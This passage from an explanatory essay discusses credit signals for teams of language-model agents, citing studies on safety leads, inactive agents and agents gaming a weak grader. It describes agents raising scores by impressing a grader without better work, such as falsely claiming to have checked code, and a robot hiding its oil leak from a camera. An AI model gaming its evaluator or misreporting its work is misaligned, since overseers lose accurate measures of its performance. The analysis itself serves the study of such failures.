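| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
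| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. This gave one agent the power to prevent the harm, as in the footbridge example, where a robot that crosses last and can turn the others back closes the responsibility gap. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

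The ordinary team's apparent free riding may simply reflect its agents' instructions. Each programmer had a narrow assignment, and nobody had assigned responsibility for overall safety. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the agents' instructions and authority, not their rewards, so their results don't show whether individual safety costs would have worked as well.

### Teams whose members serve different people

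Other failures in teams of language models have little to do with incentives. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study measured the group's performance but not its safety.

In one environment, agents acted for researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. Many agents did nothing, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. This inactivity is hard to explain as free riding, because an agent that never acts usually leaves its own user's jobs undone. Claude teams with a leader instructed to rank the jobs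 by value did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

In another environment, agents placed group orders in which one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues re-ran failed Opus 5 episodes to test remedies. With no change, 46% of the re-runs succeeded. Letting only a leader place the order barely raised this, to 47%, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%.

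Training on a difference cost that penalizes ordering too soon might eventually teach the agent to check its messages, but requiring the check is quicker and doesn't depend on learning. Before designing a signal, it helps to know whether the agent lacks a reason to act well or just information.

### Individual grades from a weak grader

So far, the designer could measure the outcome. Language models often learn from another model's judgement instead, so an agent can raise its score by impressing the grader without doing better work. Individual grades may create more ways to do this, because an agent only has to look useful, whereas under a shared score the team's answer has to look convincing. For example, an agent could claim to have checked the code for errors when it hasn't, and a weak grader might reward it. Every agent's grade can then rise while the team's work stays the same.

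Park compared three kinds of signal in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project for a Stanford course that used one pair of models and one type of task. Three agents based on Llama-3.1-8B discussed programming problems and submitted code. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the conversation and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the only source of reward. It had no access to the tests that showed whether the code worked.

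In one version, all three agents received the shared score. In another, the grader scored each agent's contribution separately. In the counterfactual version, an agent's credit was the team's score minus the score after replacing that agent's contribution with a new sample. Each version had five training runs, and Park tested the trained agents on 50 new problems.

| Training signal | Problems solved | Grader's score | Overpayment |
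|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Overpayment, the grader's score minus the share of problems solved, had a standard error between 0.02 and 0.08. The grader was easily fooled into scoring failing code too high. Across all the tests, its average score was 0.61 for failing code, not far below the 0.73 for working code. It gave failing code a score of at least 0.5 on 40.5% of problems, but gave working code a score below 0.5 on only 1.3%.

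Park concludes that individual grades make gaming worse, but the table shows the same overpayment, 0.25, for individual grades and the shared score. More strikingly, the grader scored the team lower under counterfactual credit than under either of the other team signals. This is hard to explain, because counterfactual credit is meant to make each agent's effect on the grader's score easier to detect, which one would expect to help the team raise that score.

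If each agent wrote one message that the others couldn't respond to, the subtracted score would be an ordinary baseline, like CCPO's solo answers, and wouldn't change what the agent learns on average. In Park's conversations, the other agents' replies stay the same when the agent's contribution changes, so the credit can miss part of its influence. This might change what the agents learn, but it doesn't make the grader better at recognising working code.

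The update rule may also matter. Park describes multiplying each agent's credit by the team's performance relative to its other attempts. If the program does this literally, an agent that makes a bad attempt worse gets a positive update, because both factors are negative. Given these doubts, the project is interesting evidence that the choice of credit signal affects gaming, but weak evidence that counterfactual credit prevents it.

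### A clearer signal of the wrong harm

Counterfactual credit can fix a signal that is too diluted for an agent to learn from. It can't fix a wrong measure of harm. Suppose the designer measures $M = C + E$, where $C$ is the true shared cost and $E$ is the measurement error. The difference cost is then

$$\big[C(a) - C(a_{-i}, d_i)\big] + \big[E(a) - E(a_{-i}, d_i)\big]$$

The difference cost cancels any error that agent $i$ can't influence. For example, it doesn't change if a grader gives every team 0.2 too much. But errors that the agent can cause remain in its signal, and they are easier to detect once the other agents' noise is gone.

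Suppose a warehouse robot leaks 10 litres of oil a day, and a camera measures the leaks. Driving more slowly would reduce the leak to 6 litres. Parking over the puddle would leave the leak at 10 litres but reduce the camera's reading to 1. If the robot is in a fleet of 100 that learn from the total reading, the other robots' leaks might hide both effects for a long time. If it learns from a difference cost based on the camera instead, it can soon learn to park over the puddle.
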